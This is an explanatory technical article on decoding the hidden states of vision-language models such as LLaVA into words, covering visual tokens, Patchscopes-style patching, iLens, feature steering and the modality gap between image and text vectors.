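# Decoding the Hidden States of Vision-Language Models into Natural Language

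## How an image becomes vectors inside a language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned documents. Most combine two existing networks. One turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and the other is a language model, trained to predict text, which receives the picture as vectors rather than pixels.

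A language model processes its input in a series of steps, called layers. The vector it holds at one position of the input after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Researchers can translate a hidden state into words, called the readout, by projecting the vector onto the model's vocabulary, copying it into a second prompt, looking for similar vectors that came from known sentences, or training another model to describe it. Most of these methods began as tools for text, where a hidden state comes from a sentence. It isn't obvious that they should also work for images, where a hidden state comes from a small square of the picture.

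### One photograph in LLaVA

Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, so the research relies on open models. A common choice is LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which connects a vision encoder, CLIP, to a language model, Vicuna. The vision encoder turns an image into one vector per patch. CLIP learned from captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Exposure to language helps an encoder but isn't necessary. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, also built models on DINOv2, an encoder that learned without any text, and got usable though clearly worse captions.

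The improved version, LLaVA-1.5, comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It takes a square image 336 pixels on a side. The encoder cuts this into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, the result is the *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder turns every patch into a vector and passes all 576 through its own layers, where each patch can exchange information with every other:

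$$[v_1, \dots, v_{576}] = \mathrm{Enc}(\text{image}), \qquad v_i \in \mathbb{R}^{1024}$$

These vectors have the wrong size for the language model. A small trained network, the connector, converts them one at a time. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix, and in LLaVA-1.5 it is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

$$p_i = W v_i \quad \text{(LLaVA)}, \qquad p_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v_i) \quad \text{(LLaVA-1.5)}$$

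In the larger LLaVA-1.5, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out, each $p_i$ has 5,120 numbers, the same as the vector for a word.

The text takes a simpler route. A tokenizer splits it into word pieces, and the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for each word piece in the vocabulary, supplies the vector: $e_j = W_E[t_j]$ for word piece $t_j$. The model then puts the two lists end to end:

$$h^{(0)} = [p_1, \dots, p_{576},\; e_1, \dots, e_M]$$

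A short system text usually comes before the image, and a question such as "What is on the table?" adds only a handful of vectors, so the image takes up nearly the whole sequence. Models that split a larger image into several crops use more image vectors, up to 2,880 in LLaVA-NeXT.

Each of the 576 vectors is called a visual token, as is the vector at the same position in every later layer. A patch's visual token may not describe that patch, because the encoder has already mixed information across the image. In practice, much of the information about an object stays in or near the tokens that cover it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the visual tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, with an average vector. LLaVA-1.5 then failed to name the object in 72% of the cases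 where its description had previously named it.

### What the layers do to the sequence

From here on the language model treats visual tokens and text tokens alike. Each layer computes two updates for every position and adds them to what was there before:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this sum rather than overwriting it, a hidden state usually changes gradually from one layer to the next.

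The term $a_i$ comes from attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. Each position computes a weight for every position it may draw on and collects a weighted sum of their contents:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned linear transformations of the hidden states, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The products in $QK^\top$ measure how well one position matches another, the softmax turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and $M$ is a mask that excludes some positions. The other term, $f_i$, comes from a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

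After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state at the final position $n$ into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next one:

$$p(\text{next word piece}) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_n^{(L)} W_U)$$

The model needs this calculation only where it is about to produce text, so it never has to apply $W_U$ to a visual token. Researchers can still apply $W_U$ to visual tokens at any layer, a technique called the logit lens.

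Other methods compare hidden states with each other, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, which is useful here because visual tokens at the input are typically much longer vectors than text tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_k s_k d_k$, where $b$ is a fixed offset and most of the strengths $s_k$ are zero. Researchers then try to name each direction $d_k$ by collecting the inputs for which $s_k$ is large.

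### Why the order of image and question matters

A language model generates text from left to right, so its attention has a causal mask. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 when position $j$ comes at or before position $i$, and minus infinity when it comes later. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero, so no position receives information from later ones. LLaVA applies the same mask to visual tokens, as *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) points out, although a picture has no natural reading order. Inside the language model, the first patch therefore receives nothing from the other patches, while the last can draw on all of them.

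A prompt usually starts with system text, followed by the image and then the question. In such a prompt, the mask prevents visual tokens from depending on the question, so all 576 hidden states are the same at every layer whether the question is about the dog or the weather. Any readout from them therefore describes what the model has extracted from the picture in general.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a more recent open model, by comparing each visual token it computes when given an image and a question with the one it computes from the image alone. With the question after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the remaining difference to the system text, which precedes the image. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. So a question can change the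 visual tokens, provided it comes before the image. But putting the question first made the answers worse. On NaturalBench, a test made of grouped questions about images, the 8-billion-parameter model got 27.0% of groups right with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. When the question came first, hundreds of visual tokens separated it from the position that produces the answer, and that position drew little on it.

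Some models relax the causal mask. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) kept it for text but let image positions attend to one another in both directions, because this worked better in their experiments.

### Three designs

LLaVA puts visual tokens in the input sequence, next to the text. Most readout methods assume this design because it gives every patch a position in the sequence and a hidden state at every layer.

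The second design keeps the image out of the sequence and feeds it in at the layers. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, took a language model, froze its weights, and inserted new attention blocks between its layers. Through these blocks the text positions draw on the image, which a separate module has already condensed into 64 vectors. In simplified form, each block computes

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h, p)$$

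with $\alpha$ starting at zero, so that at the outset the model behaves exactly like the original language model. The hidden states $h$ belong to text positions only. There is no residual stream for a patch, and so nothing that develops from layer to layer in the way a word's hidden state does. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained models of both designs on the same data. The image vectors changed smoothly with depth when they sat in the sequence. When separate connectors supplied them at each layer, they jumped abruptly between layers and stayed apart from the text vectors throughout. A finding about visual tokens in LLaVA therefore can't simply carry over to a model like Flamingo.

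Qwen3-VL passes image information to the language model in two ways. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token and places it in the sequence. The model also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, a variation on a technique from *DeepStack* (2024). Anyone reading a visual token in those layers has to account for image information that is still being added.

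In the third design, developers train a single model from the start on mixed image and text tokens instead of building on a ready-made language model. Shukor and colleagues use the word "native" only for models trained this way. Their simplest version has no vision encoder, and a single linear layer turns raw patches into vectors. *Emu3.5* (2025) converts images into discrete codes, so each image token is identified by a code number rather than a word. Its vocabulary has 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 vision tokens, and the model learns to predict both.

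Papers differ in which models they call "native". *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) also applies the term to Qwen3-VL, which starts from a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model. The survey still describes models with a dedicated vision encoder, including Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5, as the dominant approach to image understanding.

### A vector with no word attached

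For a text token, a researcher knows which word went in. The hidden state may change greatly over the layers, until it is far from that word, but the researcher can still check a readout against the sentence. A visual token has no such label. It represents 1/576 of a picture, perhaps the edge of a sleeve against a wall, and there may be no single right word for that patch.

Training doesn't supply one either. Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages. In the first, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, only the connector's matrix $W$ changed. In the second, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, the language model changed too. Both stages minimised the same quantity:

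$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

where $y_t$ runs over the word pieces of the caption or answer. Visual tokens affect this loss only by making those words easier or harder to predict. No term compares $p_i$ with a row of $W_E$, or rewards a visual token for resembling the word for what it shows.

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of native models that were identical except that one model in each pair received the same blank vector in place of every image vector. That model's loss on the text accompanying images was higher, by roughly 3% at the smallest training budgets and 8% at the largest. Image vectors clearly carry something the model uses, and training determines how they carry it.

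The connector's output vectors might end up resembling word vectors anyway. The language model is frozen during the first stage and has only ever processed word vectors, so imitating them may be the easiest way for the connector to produce input the model can use. Liu and colleagues describe this stage as "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". But compatibility may not require resemblance. Soft prompts, which are input vectors tuned to steer a language model, can work reliably without matching any word in its vocabulary. Neo and colleagues describe the connector's output as soft prompts that have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues later found that how far this holds depends heavily on the language model. Once the second stage begins, the language model can also adapt to the connector.

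Whether words can describe a visual token therefore has to be tested by experiment. One test is to copy the vector into a text prompt, as the Patchscopes method does with hidden states from text, and see whether the model names what the patch shows. Image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of their shared space (the modality gap), which raises the questions of what a map from one to the other must preserve and at which layers the two come closest. Experiments can also test whether readouts improve when the vector is compared with words in context, or when a second model learns to produce the description, and what readouts miss when the information is spread over many patches or has no good name. When a readout does fit the picture, a further question is whether the model's answer depends on what the readout describes.

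## Copying an image vector into a text prompt

Language models are good at repeating a word they have just processed. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to read hidden states. It copies a hidden state from one run of a model into a second prompt, at a position where the model would normally repeat or describe a word. The text the model then generates is the readout. Replacing a hidden state in one run with one from another is called patching.

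### How Patchscopes works

On the source side, a researcher chooses a prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. Together these pick out one hidden state, $h_i^{(\ell)}$. On the target side there is another prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, a model $M^*$ (often the same one) and a layer $\ell^*$. A mapping function $f$ connects the two sides:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

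The bar marks a hidden state in the target run. The target model processes $T$ as usual up to layer $\ell^*$, where the researcher overwrites one vector, and the remaining layers compute with the replacement. The function $f$ can be the identity, which leaves the copied vector unchanged, or a learned matrix with an offset, or something more complex.

In a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) take the source text "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" and copy the hidden state at "It" after layer 4. The target prompt is

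`cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?`

The words are random and only the pattern matters. A model that follows the pattern repeats whatever replaces the question mark. When the vector from "It" replaced the question mark, the model generated "Patchscopes", so four layers were enough to link the pronoun to its referent.

Once the vector has been copied, the rest of the source text can't contribute anything further, but the target run can still add knowledge. If a researcher copies the vector for "France" into "The capital of X is" and gets "Paris", the later layers may have supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining layers can recover the information from the vector, not that the vector contains it explicitly.

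The logit lens is the special case where $\ell^*$ is the last layer and $f$ is the identity. No layers remain after the patch, so the model applies the unembedding matrix directly to give $\mathrm{softmax}(h_i^{(\ell)} W_U)$. The target prompt has no effect because no attention takes place after the patch. If $f$ is instead a trained matrix with an offset, the result is the tuned lens, another earlier method.

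### What it achieved on text

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested four language models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. From about layer 10 onward, the word-repetition prompt recovered the model's eventual next word more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens.

A different target prompt produces descriptions. It lists names with short explanations ("Syria: Country in the Middle East") and ends with a placeholder, "x", for the copied vector. For the last word piece of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a royal title at layer 4 and Diana herself at layer 6. Vicuna 13B also described hidden states from the smaller Vicuna 7B, and its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model's own. Using a larger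 model didn't help with Pythia, another model family, where the smaller model already gave better descriptions than the larger one.

Patching also helped with questions that take two steps, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Moving the intermediate answer to where the second step needed it raised accuracy from 19.57% to 50%, compared with 35.71% when the prompt told the model to think step by step. But the test had only 46 questions, the researchers knew in advance how each one divided into steps, and an answer counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer produced it.

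Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed much the same method in *SelfIE*. They prompt the model to summarise a message made up of a placeholder repeated five times. At layer 3, they overwrite all five copies with the same hidden state. In a test built from text adventure games, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had to identify which of two states an object was in from the copied vector. It was right about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was similar to the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on 100 labelled examples.

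The work described so far concerned only text. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun wrote that they were excited about "the exploration of multimodal (image and text) representations". The original paper also did not settle "which mapping functions would enable patching across models from different families".

### The same steps with a photograph

Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a sofa, and the model is the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The dog's head covers the pixel 200 from the left and 150 from the top. Patches are 14 pixels wide, so this pixel lies in column 14 and row 10, counting both from zero. Each row has 24 patches, so the patch's index is 10 × 24 + 14 = 254, and its token is the 255th of the 576 visual tokens. Running the model once on the photograph gives the hidden state of every visual token at every layer. The run doesn't need a question, because the causal mask prevents visual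 tokens from attending to text that comes after them.

The target prompt can be the word-repetition prompt from before, processed by the language model inside LLaVA with no image present. At the question mark, the researcher writes in the visual token:

$$\bar h_{?}^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow h_{255}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $f$ is the identity, which is at least possible because the connector has already given visual tokens the same dimension as word vectors. If the method works, the next word is "dog", or perhaps "ear" or "fur". The description prompt would produce a phrase instead, and "The colour of x is" would produce a single attribute.

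A vector taken directly from the vision encoder must first pass through the connector, which then serves as $f$. Models without visual tokens in the sequence need a different procedure. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers four model families, each of which required its own patching adapter, including Llama-3.2-Vision, where the image enters through cross-attention.

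Choosing the layers is harder. The simplest option is to copy the vector into the layer it came from, $\ell^* = \ell$. On text, Ghandeharioun and colleagues extracted attributes most reliably when the source and target layers were both in the lower half of the model. They think late source layers did worse because hidden states there shift towards predicting the next word. Visual tokens may not follow this pattern, since LLaVA isn't trained to predict anything at their positions. The experiments in *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also suggest that moving visual tokens between layers does less harm than moving text tokens.

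### What can go wrong

The target prompt has one slot, and a dog may cover a hundred visual tokens. A single token from the dog's flank could yield "brown" or "fur" without the method having failed. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, ran into the same difficulty with a related method. They average all the visual tokens that cover an object,

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} p_i$$

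where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of those tokens, and replace the language model with a linear approximation of how it would answer a fixed question about $\hat v$. When the question was which of four colours an object had, the approximation was right 72.5% of the time. The full model, working from the separate tokens, reached 90.0%. Some of the difference must come from the linear approximation rather than the averaging, but an average does discard the arrangement of the parts. The alternative is to fill several slots at once, with a different visual token in each of SelfIE's five placeholders, for example. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list patching several tokens at once among their ideas for future work.

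The length of the vector can also cause trouble. In models like Vicuna, each layer rescales a hidden state to a standard length before computing its updates, so the updates depend on the direction of the vector and hardly at all on its length. But the layer adds them to the original, unscaled vector. If a visual token is $c$ times as long as the vector the layer would normally find there, the result is

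$$c\,h + u(h)$$

where $u(h)$ is the same update as before. With $c = 10$, the update turns the vector only about a tenth as far. The remaining layers then barely process it, and the readout at the question mark drifts towards what the logit lens would have returned. Positions after the slot suffer less, because attention also works with the rescaled version. Shrinking the copied vector to the length of the one it replaces would fix this, though $f$ would then no longer be the identity. It would do nothing about a difference in direction, which a map between image and text vectors would have to correct.

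The target prompt can also supply the answer. If a patch from a photograph of a cat yields "cat" in the prompt above, the word may have come from the picture or from `cat->cat`. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) raise the general objection that attention can bring in information from anywhere in the target prompt after the patch. The placeholder can interfere too. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the vector for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 or later, Vicuna 13B began to describe "x" as a placeholder or a variable. The patch replaces "x" only at the target layer, so later positions can still draw on the original "x" in lower layers.

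Chen and colleagues have a partial remedy. They generate the description, then score each word $w_t$ by how much the copied vector raised its probability:

$$r_t = P(w_t \mid T, w_{<t}, h) - P(w_t \mid T, w_{<t})$$

In their example, a vector yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". A high score for "Mount Everest" and low scores for the other words would indicate that the vector encodes the mountain and that the model produced the rest by continuing the text. The same check would work for an image vector, and it would show whether the prompt would have produced a word such as "cat" even without the vector.

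### Trials on visual tokens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran Patchscopes on visual tokens as a baseline for their own method, iLens. Unlike Patchscopes, iLens uses no target prompt. It passes the hidden state through the model's remaining layers, letting it attend only to itself, and then uses the unembedding matrix to turn the result into words. Unlike the logit lens, it therefore keeps the processing of the later layers.

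They tested 14 models on five kinds of visual concept: shapes and colours in computer-generated scenes, and objects, attributes and non-spatial relations in photographs. A readout counted as correct if the right word ranked in the top ten for at least one of the object's visual tokens. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over all layers, for the five models they report in most detail.

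| Model | Logit lens, all tasks | Patchscopes, all tasks | iLens, all tasks | Patchscopes, objects | Patchscopes, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1 | 25.1 | 54.7 | 51.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6 | 57.5 | 60.7 | 80.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.9 | 31.6 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 10.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 19.9 |
| Show-o2-7B | 15.8 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 88.8 | 34.3 |

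Copying an image vector into a text prompt works, and on average it beats the logit lens in all five models. It names objects far better than relations. But the scoring is generous, because the method gets 400 chances to include the right word for an object that covers 40 visual tokens. The average probability that Patchscopes gave the right word, across an object's tokens, was between 0.5% and 4.9% depending on the model, so someone who copied one arbitrary token from one arbitrary layer would seldom get a confident correct answer.

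It's less clear how much the target prompt distorts these results. If the prompt had leaked correct answers, Patchscopes should have scored higher than iLens, but on images it scored lower, so the prompt may have hurt more than it helped. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because iLens also damps the updates of the last layers and the results of Patchscopes depend on the prompt and layers chosen. One of the text results does look like leakage. On a task about the order of arithmetic operations, Patchscopes scored 62% in each of three Qwen models ranging from 4 to 27 billion parameters, while iLens scored between 14% and 38%. We would expect such uniform scores if the prompt contributed much of the answer.

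These trials scored single words. Nobody appears to have published scores for sentence-length descriptions of a copied visual token.

Most other patching experiments on images locate information in a model without putting what a vector means into words. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024), a typical example, copies the image's hidden states from an early layer of LLaVA-7B into every later layer up to layer 20, then checks whether the model can still identify who or what is in the picture. For some entities, states from before layer 5 were enough.

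Vectors can also be copied from text into image tasks. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) takes a hidden state that encodes a task from written examples and copies it into a run where the query is an image. This worked better than putting the written examples in the prompt. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) nearly reverses Patchscopes. It uses models that can generate images as well as text, and copies a hidden state from text over the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", so the readout is a picture.

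### Describing a feature on a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) keep the vector on the image side instead of copying it into the text prompt. They give the vision encoder a blank white image, add one known direction inside the encoder, and ask the language model to describe the picture.

The directions, or features, come from a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 8,192 entries, which they trained on the encoder's middle layer with 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. To describe feature $k$, they add its direction $d_k$ at every position of the white image:

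$$v_j^{(\ell)} \leftarrow v_j^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, d_k \qquad \text{for all patches } j$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength and was tuned on 500 features. The altered vectors then pass through the rest of the encoder, the connector and the language model, which completes the sentence "The highlighted element in the image is a". Black images and random noise gave results similar to those from white images.

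This design avoids several of the problems above. The connector does the conversion, so there is no separate $f$ to find. The feature fills the whole image instead of one slot, and $\alpha$ controls the length of the added vector.

Ferrando and colleagues compared steering, their name for the blank-image method, with the usual approach of describing a feature from the images that activate it most. For the latter, they showed a model the top five images, with the active regions marked by a heatmap, and asked what the images had in common. They also built a hybrid that shows the model the same five images with the feature's direction added to them.

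They scored the descriptions in several ways. One score measures the overlap between the patches where the feature is active and the part of the image that a segmentation model marks as fitting the description. Another test uses an image generator to make pictures from the description. Its AUROC is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

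| Encoder and layer | Method | Overlap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| | Top images | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| | Hybrid | 0.203 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3-14B, middle | Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| | Top images | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| | Hybrid | 0.203 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 3, later | Steering | 0.204 | 0.773 |
| | Top images | 0.186 | 0.857 |
| | Hybrid | 0.183 | 0.908 |

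Steering alone matches the location of a feature well, but pictures drawn from its descriptions activate the feature less reliably. The hybrid has the best AUROC throughout. When the researchers blacked out the inactive regions instead of using heatmaps, overlap rose and AUROC fell for both methods that use images. The hybrid then had the best overlap in the two middle layers, but steering still led in the later one.

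Steering conveys information about the feature. In a control on 1,000 features, adding a random direction of the same length lowered AUROC from 0.691 to 0.439, and the pictures drawn from the resulting descriptions barely activated the features.

Descriptions also improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, with the encoder and its features held fixed. A poor description from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no describable meaning. But when given the white image and the prompt with no feature added, the 27B version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight, while the 4B and 12B versions correctly reported a blank space. If the 27B model describes a bird when a feature is added, the bird may come from this default rather than from the feature.

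Steering has an advantage when a feature often appears next to something more eye-catching. For example, one feature responded to branches, but the top-images method described it as a bird perched on a branch because the photographs contained birds. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In InternVL3, the top-images method with heatmaps described an animal in 125 cases where steering had identified background, and the hybrid did so in 117. Blacking out the inactive regions reduced the 125 cases to 19, so much of the problem seems to come from how the images are presented.

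Steering describes a single direction in the encoder, but a visual token combines many. The sparse autoencoder keeps 25 features active for each patch, so fully describing one patch of the dog would take 25 separate descriptions, each with its own strength, and someone would still have to combine them.

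## What a map from image vectors to text vectors must do

In the earlier example, a researcher copied a visual token from a photograph of a dog into a text prompt without changing it. This works only as far as image vectors already follow the conventions of text vectors. Where they don't, the mapping function $f$ has to translate, and a simple form for it is

$$f(v) = A\,(v-\mu_I) + \mu_T$$

Here $\mu_I$ is the average image vector, $\mu_T$ is the average text vector and $A$ is a matrix. Subtracting $\mu_I$ removes what all image vectors have in common, $A$ adjusts dimension, length and direction, and adding $\mu_T$ moves the result to where text vectors lie. Methods that only compare vectors can skip adding $\mu_T$ and subtract it from the text vectors instead.

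Matching the dimensions is the easiest part. $A$ can have whatever shape the two models require, and in LLaVA the connector already handles this step. But equal dimensions only make the arithmetic possible, since two networks can both use 5,120 numbers and store entirely different information in them.

### The modality gap

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions, and both produce a single vector of length 1 in a shared space. A photograph and its caption ought to land close together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the images all sit in one region and the captions in another. They measured this modality gap as the difference between the two averages:

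$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

where $x_i$ is an image vector and $y_i$ the vector of its caption. For 5,000 captioned photographs the length of $\Delta$ was 0.82, in a space where no two vectors can be more than 2 apart.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how such an offset can distort comparisons between image and text vectors. Let the text vectors be cat (5, 1), dog (5, −1) and comma (−1, 0), and let the image vectors be a cat patch (−3, 1) and a dog patch (−3, −1). The second coordinate separates cats from dogs in both modalities. But the first coordinate is larger and has more effect on the cosine similarity, so the cat patch is closest to the comma.

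The text vectors average (3, 0) and the image vectors (−3, 0). Subtracting each modality's own average turns the words into (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−4, 0), and the cat patch into (0, 1). Its cosine similarities change as follows:

| Cat patch compared with | cat | dog | comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | −0.87 | −0.99 | 0.95 |
| After centring | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |

Centring gives the right answer here, but only if the averages come from varied images and varied text. If the image average came from cat patches alone, subtracting it from a cat patch would remove the cat along with the offset, leaving (0, 0).

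Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues point first to the starting weights. Even an untrained network's outputs fall within a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. CLIP's training then preserves the separation. It rewards a high cosine for matching image–caption pairs and a low one for mismatched pairs, and at CLIP's own settings, moving the image and text vectors closer together increased the training loss. When Liang and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch, one that started with a gap of 1.19 ended at 1.30, while one that started with almost none ended at 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the training objective, because a gap remained in a simulation without the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible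 causes, including too little training and captions that leave out much of the picture.

Whether centring helps depends on the task. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) applies the subtraction in the example and reports better search results in collections that mix images with text, where a text query otherwise tends to rank any text above any image. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), shifting the vectors to close the gap made CLIP clearly worse at classifying images. The offset probably did little harm there before the shift, because a classifier compares an image only with text labels, which are all on the other side of the gap. A readout that compares a visual token only with words is similar to the classifier, though an offset can still favour the wrong word, as the comma shows.

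Centring also leaves some mismatch between image and text vectors. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) describes a case where the distance between the averages fell by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020, while the mismatch that remains after centring stayed at 0.685. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trace the remaining mismatch to directions specific to images or to text. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder trained to prefer directions common to both, and removing the image-only and text-only directions closed the gap without hurting performance.

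All of this concerns CLIP's shared space, where one vector represents a whole image. The explanations may not apply to visual tokens in LLaVA, because its language model doesn't learn from matched and mismatched image-text pairs. Subtracting an average is possible in either case.

### Length

Visual tokens have longer vectors than text tokens, but the size of the difference varies between models. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports lengths of 10 to 1,000 for visual tokens and 0.3 to 1 for text tokens on the same set of photographs. Krojer and colleagues found some visual tokens with lengths above 100,000 in models built on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Ordinary training doesn't correct the difference. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that some connectors shrink the vectors considerably, but that a large difference remained in every model it covers.

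Although cosine similarity ignores vector length, length does affect centring, which subtracts the average vector from each one. Suppose 575 of an image's visual tokens have length 10 and one has length 100,000. That one token contributes a vector of length about 174 to the average, so subtracting the average would turn the other 575 into nearly the same large vector. Rescaling the vectors to a common length before averaging avoids this. For patching, the result must then be rescaled again to suit the receiving layer.

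### Directions

Suppose the image vectors in the example had their second coordinates swapped, with the cat patch at (−3, −1) and the dog patch at (−3, 1). Centring would then match the cat patch with "dog". Changing the vector's length wouldn't fix this, so $A$ would have to flip the second axis.

When can a matrix bring all the directions into line? Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give the exact condition. Let concept $i$ have image vector $v_i$ and text vector $w_i$. A linear map that sends every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

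$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

If the image vector for a zebra equals the vector for a horse plus the vector for stripes, the same sum must hold for the text vectors. A map that also preserves all distances, such as a rotation, requires any two concepts to be as similar in images as they are in text. This does not hold for one pair of photographs whose captions both describe a small bird on a branch. The captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the images have a similarity of −0.06.

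Gideoni and colleagues also tested 15,455 analogies, such as king to queen as man to woman, using an average of several pictures for each concept. Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, and every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that no linear map can match the two sets of vectors. But an exact linear map from images to text is impossible if a relation holds among the image vectors and not among the text vectors, and they mostly found the reverse. Analogies that hold only in text rule out an exact linear map from text to images, which a readout doesn't need.

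An exact fit would be weak evidence that the map works for other concepts. In the original example, multiplying the first coordinate by −5/3 sends both patches onto "cat" and "dog" without any centring, but two points in two dimensions are easy to fit. A matrix acting on 1,024 numbers can fit as many as 1,024 concepts perfectly if none of their image vectors is a linear combination of the others. It would then work like a phrasebook, with a separate entry for each concept, so the map has to be tested on concepts that were not used to fit it.

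### Many patches, few words

A map that converts one vector at a time does not determine which image vectors to compare with which words. Connectors handle this differently. LLaVA's connector converts each patch separately. *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) contrasts this with connectors that use attention to condense the patches into a set of learned query vectors. An early system described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) mapped the encoder's output to one long vector and cut that into $n$ pieces, each the size of a word vector.

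A readout needs a rule of its own. Two obvious ones score a word $w$ by its average match or by its best match:

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i f(v_i),\, w\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_i\, \cos\big(f(v_i),\, w\big)$$

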